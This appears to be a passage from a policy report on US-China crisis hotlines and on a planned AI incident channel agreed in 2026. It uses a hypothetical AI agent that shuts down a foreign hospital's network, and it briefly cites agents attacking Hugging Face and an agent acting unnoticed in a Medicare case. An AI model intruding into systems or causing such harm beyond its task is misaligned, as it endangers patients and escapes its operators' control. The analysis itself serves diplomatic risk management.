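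Confusion explains ten or twelve hours without an answer on a Sunday better than strategy does. But it doesn't explain 1999, when Jiang was taking Yeltsin's calls, or 2023, when the defence ministry gave a reason for refusing. Nor is the problem limited to Americans. During border fighting in 1969, Kosygin tried to reach Mao Zedong on a hotline, but a Chinese operator, acting without orders, called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. According to the Los Angeles Times, Premier Zhou Enlai laughed when he told President Nixon the story three years later. Confusion and strategy both seem to be real causes, and they need different remedies. A better-organised ministry would have helped Prueher, but probably not Austin.

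### Whether an AI accident would be different

If B is China and A is the United States, the hospital incident involves no ships or aircraft near the Chinese coast, so Beijing could discuss it without endorsing American patrols. That removes the objection behind many of the refused calls. But Fortune reports that Chinese leaders see the hotline as a way for the United States to escape the consequences of a provocation. They might also think that an AI channel lets American companies release agents carelessly, because Washington can always call afterwards and say it was an accident.

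The 1999 bombing comes closest to testing this. The two governments were not arguing over territory, and the caller wanted to apologise for a mistake, but Jiang still kept him waiting for nearly a week. Three Chinese journalists had died and crowds were in the streets, so an early conversation might have made Jiang look forgiving. If patients died because of an American AI agent and the public knew, China's leader would be under similar pressure. An intrusion that only the two governments knew about should be easier to discuss.

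China seems more willing to talk when it wants to learn something from the caller. In 2020 its leaders wanted to know whether an attack was coming. Chen thinks Li took the January 2021 call largely because Beijing was unsure where American politics was heading. Beijing would have a similar reason to answer while the hospital is offline, since only the Americans know what the agent is and perhaps how to stop it. A call is most likely to go unanswered after the hospital recovers, when the two sides would mostly have blame to discuss.

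The prospects look worse if the agent is Chinese and the hospital is American. The balloon episode suggests that Beijing may underestimate an incident that Americans consider serious. Hu's and Wu's arguments also apply here. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. A government in that position has reason not to send a notice, because the purpose of a notice is to describe how a system failed.

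The need for approval from the top would carry over almost unchanged. Beijing could hear about a hospital intrusion from the hospital, the province, the police and the internet regulator, and their reports might conflict as much as those from Hainan did. A new line to Washington would not help reconcile them.

But leaders can give permission in advance. They seem to have done so for satellite collision warnings, which are sent over the space line that Chen dates to 2015. They could plausibly do the same for the technical facts of an AI incident, such as which servers an agent is using and how to shut it down. A Chinese duty officer seems much less likely to have standing permission to discuss who was at fault.

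### Text lines and permanent staff

Ruhl argues that the text-only line he proposes would be easier to protect from damage in a war. Its main advantage with China is that a lower-level official could confirm receipt without waiting for the leadership to approve an answer.

The United States has received confirmations like this before, with little benefit. In 2016, the Chinese crew confirmed the American radio messages but kept the drone. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, says in Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he says, they promised to respond once the leadership was ready, and then nothing happened.

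In those cases, however, the Americans needed China to do or say something. A warning about an AI agent can be useful even if nobody replies. If A sends the addresses of the servers the agent is using, B's technicians can block them while B's leaders are still deciding what to say. A confirmation would tell A that it can stop trying the embassy and every other route. An automatic receipt shows only that a machine has the message, while a confirmation from a named officer shows that someone has read it.

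A question, unlike a warning, needs an answer. If B's hospital is down and B asks A what the program is, a confirmation that A received the question does not help the hospital. A duty to answer questions, like the one attached to some of the 1976 ATOM messages, would cover that case and still leave the receiver of a warning free to stay silent. Beijing might accept this more readily than a general duty to reply, because it would often be the one asking, but it could still ignore the duty when an American question was embarrassing.

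Permanent watch staff would help on nights and weekends. American and Russian technicians send each other test messages every hour, so someone at each end should notice quickly if the line fails. A staffed desk in Beijing could have taken Prueher's first call on the Sunday morning of the collision and begun looking for someone to deal with it. It could not have given him the leadership's answer, so it might have saved only part of the ten to twelve hours.

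Staff who rotate through a watch desk also lack the personal contacts that helped Prueher later that week. Before the crisis, an aide to Jiang had told Prueher that the foreign ministry would not always present Jiang's views as Jiang wished, and had named two people close to the president whom he could approach instead. Prueher had tea with both before he needed their help. Freeman and McFarland propose a similar contact on the American side, a nonpartisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council who would keep the job when administrations change. Prueher doubts that his approach would work as well under Xi Jinping.

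For an AI channel, the staff's standing instructions matter more than their hours. The two governments could agree on a few things a duty officer may do without approval: confirm a message, ask for a missing detail, and pass technical information straight to a named emergency response team. In the hospital case, that might be enough to get the agent out of the network before either leadership had settled on its position. Without such permission, an officer could only promise to check, as the staff on the Defense Telephone Link did.

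## Whether the channel stays on AI

Disputes over other issues can disrupt an AI channel in three ways. Officials can spend its meetings on another subject, such as chip exports. A government can close the channel in protest over something unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan, and then even a duty officer with standing permission to pass on server addresses can't use it. Or a government can use the channel to bargain, offering AI cooperation or threatening to end it to win a concession elsewhere. One dispute can lead to all three, but they need different remedies. For example, a tighter agenda may keep meetings on AI, but it won't bring back a government that has stopped attending.

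### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but they didn't agree on what the talks were for. The White House described them as talks about safety and the risks of advanced AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned only a dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published before the delegations met. Brookings warned that the talks could be derailed if China raised American export controls on advanced chips, or if the United States raised China's use of AI for domestic surveillance. The agenda in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) allowed for both subjects, because it ended with "other issues of respective concern".

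In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended the Geneva meeting said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Americans brought a grievance too, raising concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese summary, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), mentions Beijing's objection to American restrictions and its wish for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

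Singer traces the failure to the people each side sent. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift the export controls. That description fits the delegations' leaders better than their other members. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translated, the head of the ministry's North America department chaired the meeting with two American technology officials, but he also brought officials from technical agencies (the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator).

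Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Beijing may find notices about AI accidents easier to accept than talks about what companies may build, because the notices don't restrict anything.

The Geneva talks produced no agreement. Six months later, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That question was much narrower, and agreeing on it probably didn't require either side to change its plans. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it didn't seem interested. The dialogue lapsed without a protest or a bargain because one government no longer cared much about it.

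Other subjects are more likely to disrupt a dialogue than a hotline, because hotline messages would follow a form with fields for details such as server addresses, which leaves little space for arguments about chips. But if the dialogue stalls, the two governments may never agree on that form.

### Trading AI cooperation for something else

The Chinese complaint at Geneva suggests a trade that Singer calls "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer wants Washington to reject this trade, as it did in 2024.

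Scholars of issue linkage have found good reasons for some trades of concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett (1979), in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*, considered deals that would benefit one government much more than the other. Governments seldom pay each other cash to even out the gains, but they can add a second subject that favours the government that would gain less.

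Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese incident notices would benefit the United States by 3 points but harm China by 1, because they reveal failures that China would rather hide. American help with testing methods would benefit China by 3 points and harm the United States by 1. Each deal would fail alone because one government would lose from it, but both would gain from the two deals together.

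| Deal | Gain to the United States | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | 3 | −1 |
| Help with testing methods | −1 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Both, plus an end to American arms sales to Taiwan | −10 | 12 |

The last row shows how a trade can go wrong. James Sebenius pointed out in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding a subject to a negotiation can destroy a possible deal, and removing one can make a deal possible. American negotiators removed several subjects in December 1962, when they separated the hotline from plans for general disarmament.

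Linkage can also change who supports a deal at home. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), Christina Davis studied American negotiations with Japan and Europe over farm trade. Farm lobbies resisted opening their markets, but when the talks tied agriculture to other goods, exporters had a reason to push for the whole deal. Similarly, chip makers might support an AI channel if it helped them sell to China. But officials who oppose those sales would then have a reason to oppose the channel.

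These theories are mainly about reaching an agreement, but a trade that helps create a channel can make it more fragile later. If China sent incident notices in return for chips, a new American export rule would give China a reason to stop. A trade is safer if both sides complete it at the start, for example by supplying equipment or training, because neither can then threaten to withhold its part. Keeping agreements separate also helps. Russia's missile launch notices were covered by a separate agreement from New START, which helped them continue when that treaty broke down.

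### When suspending a channel pays

A government can also try to win a concession by suspending a channel that already exists. If it cares only about the bargain, suspending pays when:

chance of a concession × value of the concession > cost of losing the channel

Suppose a government thinks suspending the channel has a 0.3 chance of winning a concession worth 10 (these numbers are also invented). Its expected gain is 3, so it should suspend if it values the channel at 2 but not if it values the channel at 4. In the second case, the chance of success would have to be above 0.4 to justify suspending.

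The loss in this rule is the loss to the government that suspends the channel. The other government's losses matter too, because they affect how likely it is to give way. A channel therefore gives a government the most leverage when that government barely needs it and the other side needs it badly.

One remedy would be to give the channel more uses, so that both governments would lose more if it were suspended. If adding cybercrime requests and military notices raised that loss from 2 to 4, suspension would no longer be worthwhile in the example. But the other government would also depend on the channel more and might concede more readily. If the chance of a concession rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected gain would be 5, and suspension would be worthwhile again. The channel would also be exposed to more disputes, because an indictment or an encounter with a spy plane would involve the same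 offices that handle AI incidents.

A government may also suspend a channel just to show anger, which can be worth something even if the other side concedes nothing, especially with an audience at home. In the example with a loss of 4 and an expected gain of 3, a display of anger worth 2 would make suspension worthwhile.

During the hospital incident, A could grow more tempted by the hour to demand a concession. If A put the chance of getting one at 0.8, its expected gain would be 8. A's best reason not to demand one is that the next agent may come from B and enter a hospital in A. That reason is weaker if A has far more companies running agents abroad than B does, or if A's leaders don't expect to be in office next time.

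### The suspensions of 2014, 2022 and 2024

In May 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking six American organisations. The officers allegedly stole trade secrets and other information useful to Chinese state-owned companies in nuclear power, metals and solar products, according to CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2014*. The Hindu reported that China suspended the two countries' cyber working group barely an hour after the announcement. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Washington of a "lack of sincerity" about solving cyber problems through dialogue and demanded that it withdraw the indictment.

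The same ministry had been far slower after the 2001 collision, so its speed in 2014 suggests that officials had either prepared the suspension in advance or thought losing the working group would do little harm.

The working group dealt only with cyber issues, and a dispute about cyber issues stopped it. A dispute about AI could stop an AI channel in the same way. The Los Angeles Times reports that in April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means copying much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The White House did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. But if American prosecutors charged Chinese engineers over them, suspending an AI channel would be an obvious response for Beijing.

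The 2022 suspensions were broader. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that China announced after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China cancelled three sets of military talks: the theatre commanders' talks, the defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal drugs, transnational crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

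Pelosi had already left Taiwan, and the list named no concession that would restore the talks. China Daily reported that a defence ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning", so they look more like a protest than an attempt to bargain. The list did not mention the Defense Telephone Link, but Beijing was not answering American calls anyway.

In July 2024 China publicly tied nuclear arms talks with the United States to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round of arms-control consultations, in November 2023, and American officials had been complaining for weeks that China would not agree to another. Asked about this, a spokesman said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). He said talks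 could continue if Washington respected China's "core interests" and created the necessary conditions.

*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan, together worth just over $1 billion, that Washington had approved since the November round. The State Department replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability".

The arms sales may have been a convenient reason as well as a real one, since China was already avoiding the talks before it gave this explanation. China also had less to gain from arms-control talks, because it prefers secrecy and is still building up a smaller arsenal. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads against 3,708 American ones.

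| Date | Contact | Trigger | What Beijing asked for | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Cyber working group | Indictment of five officers | Withdrawal of the indictment | A new cybercrime dialogue, December 2015 |
| August 2022 | MMCA and two other military talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Nothing specific | MMCA working group, April 2024 |
| July 2024 | Arms-control consultations | Arms sales to Taiwan | Respect for its "core interests" | None by September 2024 |

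Washington did not publicly give Beijing what it asked for in 2014 or 2024. If Chinese officials expected that, the bargaining rule alone can't explain the suspensions, and showing displeasure and how little they lost by suspending the talks must have mattered more. They may also have hoped to discourage future indictments, visits or arms sales, an effect that outsiders would find hard to detect.

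American governments also protest this way. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the Chinese balloon, even though the two sides had plenty to discuss.

### The MMCA's record

The MMCA has lasted since 1998, despite interruptions. It provides for "a stable channel for consultations" about forces that operate in accordance with international law, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*. The two governments disagree about what that law allows. China objects to American military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, while the United States considers the surveillance legal.

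After the 2001 collision, the two sides used the MMCA to argue about surveillance, military surveys and more practical matters such as an aircraft's right to land in distress. The surveillance dispute has continued ever since. When the talks resumed in April 2024, the head of the American delegation said US forces would continue to operate wherever international law allows, according to VOV's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. After a meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military again said it opposed close-in reconnaissance (CGTN, 2026).

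At that meeting, the delegations also reviewed how the two militaries had followed their rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air since the previous year, and discussed ways to improve safety. The old argument takes up part of the agenda, but it doesn't seem to prevent other work.

China cut off military contacts after the 1999 embassy bombing, when the MMCA was a year old. The best-documented gap came later, when the working group did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024 (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024). China cancelled the talks over Pelosi's visit, which explains the last 20 months of that gap, but they had already been idle for eight months.

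The two militaries then returned to the old format. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command sent a delegation to Qingdao in November 2024 for a working group and the annual plenary, which reviewed that year's two working groups. The two sides held another working group and annual session in Hawaii in November 2025, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025).

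*US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, from the Vietnamese South China Sea site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, reports criticism that the MMCA is easy to cancel because it isn't legally binding. A binding agreement might not have done much better, since Russia stopped its New START notifications while that treaty was in force.

The MMCA's Qingdao meeting took place less than four months after China suspended the arms-control consultations because of arms sales to Taiwan. Both channels dealt with military risk, and the arms sales gave China as much reason to cancel one as the other. China probably kept the MMCA because it gets more from it. Its pilots and sailors are in danger when encounters go wrong. The meetings also let its officers object to American surveillance in person, so the dispute that distracts the MMCA from safety is probably also a reason Beijing attends.

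### The ambassadorial talks

Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington learn from its talks with Beijing from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. The two governments did not recognise each other, and by some counts President Dwight Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear attack eight times. Their ambassadors met anyway, first in Geneva from August 1955 and later in Warsaw. Freeman and McFarland concede that the meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but report that the meetings are credited with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments.

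They describe the talks as quietly sustained, which is true of the period as a whole but leaves out a nine-month break. In December 1957 Washington moved its ambassador to another post and offered a more junior diplomat to replace him in the talks. Beijing refused because of the replacement's rank, and the meetings stopped. They resumed in Warsaw in September 1958 because of a military crisis that had begun about three weeks earlier, when Chinese artillery started shelling Quemoy, an island controlled by the government in Taiwan.

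The subject matter can't explain why the US-China ambassadorial talks lasted. The ambassadors agreed in September 1955 to let each other's civilians go home, but afterwards they argued mostly about Taiwan, the issue that has stopped other talks since. The ambassadors could also pass on reassurance. In June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan, the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not support one.

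The two governments had no embassies in each other's capitals, so they had few other ways to do this. Losing the talks would have harmed both of them more than postponing military meetings harmed China in 2022, when it could still stay in touch through its embassy in Washington. The talks also became more valuable in a crisis, whereas a modern working group is one of the easier things to give up.

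### Narrow scope, low publicity and regular dates

Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in it. Freeman and McFarland emphasise low publicity. There are too few cases to separate these explanations cleanly, but the record supports some more than others.

Narrow scope explains the least about why channels survive. China suspended both the cyber working group and the MMCA, although each had a limited subject, while the ambassadors kept meeting for years about the widest dispute between the two countries. A narrow subject helps more with keeping a meeting on topic and reaching agreement, as the nuclear agreement in Peru suggests. RSIS considers it impossible to separate AI talks fully from the rest of the relationship, and the suspensions support that view.

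Regular dates did not protect the MMCA in 2022, but they may have made it easier to restart in 2024, because the two militaries could resume an existing series of meetings instead of negotiating a new one. The cyber working group did not restart, and it took a presidential summit to create the new cybercrime dialogue that followed.

Low publicity has a clearer effect on the suspension rule, because a government can't make much of a display by cancelling a meeting that few people know about. The ambassadors' meetings were public knowledge, but the governments kept most of the discussion private. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers also attract little attention, and they stayed open after Russia suspended New START. But the evidence probably makes quiet contacts look more durable than they are, because outsiders may never hear about the ones that fail.

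A channel's value to both governments seems to matter most to whether it survives. This fits the ambassadorial talks and the different treatment of the MMCA and the arms-control consultations in 2024. Some evidence of how much the governments valued these channels is independent of their survival, such as the lack of embassies in the 1950s and China's preference for nuclear secrecy. Treating survival itself as proof of value would be circular. Beijing still halted the MMCA in anger over Pelosi's visit, though the channel's value may have helped to bring it back.

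Freeman and McFarland would also support unofficial contacts, such as a forum for retired American and Chinese generals and admirals, because these can continue when official talks stop. They worry about the closure or shrinking of American institutions that support such contacts, including the U.S. Institute of Peace, where both used to work. Retired officers could explain why a government has stopped answering, but they couldn't send an official notice about an AI agent and wouldn't have the logs.

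The hospital depends less on ministers still meeting than on technicians still being allowed to exchange messages. The two governments could agree in advance that suspending a dialogue does not suspend incident notices. They would give up little, and either side could still protest by publicly canceling a meeting. China would have to write the exemption into its duty officer's standing instructions, because otherwise he would be unlikely to answer just after the leadership had broken off contact with Washington.

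## The AI incident channel agreed by the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel. They said very little about how it would work, and they announced no rule to keep it open if either side suspended other talks. More is publicly known about who negotiated the channel and how both governments behaved when a new dispute over chips broke out two months later.

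### From Beijing to New York

The process began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government explicitly mentioned technology in its summary of the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, told CNBC on 14 May that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and described a "protocol" meant mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

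By September the emphasis had shifted from keeping models away from criminals to warning a rival about an accident, perhaps because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that Bessent concentrated on an incident channel in his meetings with Chinese officials before the next summit.

The first AI talks took four months to arrange. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials expected to meet before President Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September but had not set a date. Beijing seems to have left most of the agenda to Washington. Three weeks before the visit, Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China had not publicly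 set out an agenda or specific objectives. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and such direct criticism from inside the Chinese policy world is unusual.

In both countries, the people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while the government has the authority to handle a national crisis. Xiao thought that, until governments close this gap, it would be more practical for the relevant agencies to name emergency contact points for AI, which could later develop into a fuller crisis mechanism.

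Bessent presented the American proposal on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Under the plan, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the main participants as Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang. All four were also there to negotiate trade. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

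The only public evidence that China had agreed came from the American side until 26 September, when the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it. Stanciuc reported on the morning of 21 September that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but did not address it. Later that day, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that included an emergency hotline.

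### The two September texts

The White House posted its account of the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry published an eight-point summary the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and most of the Chinese wording comes from The Straits Times.

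| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The leaders agreed "on the establishment of the China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
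| Channel | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The two governments' clauses on the channel match almost word for word. This is an improvement on 2023, when they agreed to hold AI talks but gave different accounts of what the talks were for. However, each clause is only one short sentence, which is easier to agree on, and neither government specified when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information it would share.

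The two governments openly disagree only about terminology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the ministry kept writing "AI". The two texts probably cover the same systems, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an official who took the term to mean only systems far beyond human ability might not report an incident caused by a fairly ordinary agent, even one that shut down a hospital's network.

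The meeting in Manhattan and the Chinese text were only six days apart. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in October by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very tight and that the two governments would take up specific questions in November. The September agreement is therefore best read as a decision to negotiate a channel. If that negotiation goes as quickly as the one for the cybercrime hotline, which opened about eleven months after the presidents committed to it, the AI channel would open in August 2027.

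Trump also had reason to keep the agreement small. Before the summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An incident channel fits that position because it does not limit what American companies may build.

### New channel, trade officials

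A channel limited to AI incidents is new between the two countries, but the officials who negotiated it were already meeting about tariffs and rare earths. Bessent leads for the United States on both the AI dialogue and overall relations with China. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says that he and He Lifeng chaired the first AI dialogue in September and that their teams were preparing the next one within the framework for trade consultations. State television reported on 24 September that China's commerce ministry had announced the first dialogue together with the results of the eighth round of trade talks.

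A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024. He Lifeng, a vice premier, is far more senior and better placed to make the police, the internet regulator and the industry ministry work together on a procedure. Bessent can also speak directly to Trump. Neither man's usual staff would understand an AI agent's logs, so the arrangement currently comes closer to having the authority Xiao describes than the expertise.

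The Treasury's role in sanctions also creates a difficulty. Xiao recalls that Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies during an argument over whether they had copied American models. If Beijing sent the Treasury a notice about a failed model, it might worry about supplying evidence for sanctions. The confidentiality rules would have to address this, or another American office would have to receive the notices.

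The Treasury may not run the channel. Neither government has publicly named an operator, and negotiators often hand a channel to another agency. For example, the American and Chinese presidents announced the cybercrime hotline in 2015, but the Chinese end went to the Ministry of Public Security and the American end to the Department of Homeland Security.

At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on strengthening crisis communication and preventing crises between their militaries, according to the Chinese summary as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The wording implies that they had not yet signed it. The two defence ministries would naturally run whatever it sets up, since they already operate the Defense Telephone Link, but the one-page Chinese summary contained few details. It is unclear whether the memorandum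 would change the rules of that link, add another line or restate the pledge that the two militaries made in November 2025.

The United States and China made two separate commitments on crisis communication in September, and nobody has publicly explained how the commitments fit together. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the attention to working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That is a reasonable reading of their intent, but both commitments still needed a good deal of working-level negotiation before anyone could send a message.

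### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and to prevent misunderstandings between them. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the two governments were establishing the channel, so it was evidently not yet open.

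Bessent's wording also suggested what the channel would cover. In the Russian translation of his speech in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That fits the hospital case if A's company finds the intrusion first, but less well if the hospital does, because B would then be asking about a model that isn't its own. It also leaves out incidents that either government notices in a third country. Bessent was summarising and may not have meant to exclude these messages, but a duty officer with only his sentence to go by might hesitate to send them.

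The first message about an incident may well be a question from the victim more often than a report from the country that owns the model. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn what its agent had done. A channel limited to such reports would depend on the side that is sometimes the last to learn of an incident.

Chinese state media welcomed the dialogue but raised the issue of chips, which the negotiators had excluded from the September talks. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published two days after the speech, supported talks to prevent misuse but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

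### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times had reported beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. In its only sentence on AI, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

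Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

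VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks. Nobody can therefore settle the difference by checking the text. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the principle but thought that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An understanding about who makes military decisions also does not help one government warn the other that a system has failed.

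The official AI round was separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which had not replaced it. UDN reported that the two sides had set the round for 27 November and had been discussing its agenda and participants in person and online. On 24 November, the caption to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as due that month.

No report that the round took place seems to have appeared by 30 November. The two sides may have postponed it, or they may have met privately, in which case there is no public account of who attended or whether they settled any of the questions left open in September. A postponement would mean they missed the first deadline they had set themselves, though a delay of a few weeks would be minor compared with the five years that negotiators needed for the ATOM codes. Trump and Xi expected to meet again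 at the Group of 20 summit in Florida in December, which gave their officials another date to work towards.

### What the public texts leave open

By the end of November, officials and commentators had suggested some of the missing details, but the two governments had not publicly agreed on any of them.

| Question | September texts | Nearest public answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | No definition | Bessent: a serious incident involving a country's own models |
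| How serious must it be? | No threshold | The American proposal of 20 September: a national security event |
| Who sends and receives notices? | No office or staff | Triolo, to VOA: technical staff in AI safety institutions or new regulators; Xiao: contact points in the relevant agencies |
| How quickly must each side act? | No deadline | Yuyuan Tantian: a time limit for notices |
| Must companies report incidents? | No provision | Triolo, to VOA: both countries need such a system first |
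| When does the channel open? | No date | Bessent on 10 November: work was under way |

The definition of an incident affects who should staff the channel. Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A finance ministry could sensibly receive reports of a market crash, but a computer emergency team would be better for an intrusion. A stolen model might be a matter for intelligence officials, who would not want to share much about it.

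"National security event" would be a weak threshold because each government decides for itself what threatens its security. In the hospital case, A's officials could avoid an embarrassing notice by classifying a failure at one foreign hospital as a commercial accident. Kyle Chan's test of serious physical or economic harm is easier for the other side to check.

Yuyuan Tantian called for firmer rules than most of the American experts did. The account wanted the two governments to agree on which situations count as major risks and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It also wanted them to decide which incidents they must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. Part of its argument was that without these reports, the two sides cannot build a record of cases to help them understand how the risks develop.

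This proposal is encouraging if it reflects official thinking, because China has usually resisted fixed duties to communicate. But a state media account can propose ideas that the government never adopts, and Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen contained nothing so concrete. Yuyuan Tantian's proposed time limit also applies to the first notice, but American complaints about China have mostly been about replies.

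Company reporting depends on each country's laws. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal action might be slow but that California could go first and build trust and a set of rules. A state cannot operate a channel between two national governments, but it can require companies within its jurisdiction to disclose incidents, and many of the most important American AI companies are in California.

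American specialists had low expectations. Chris McGuire thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, though he said dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but said a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

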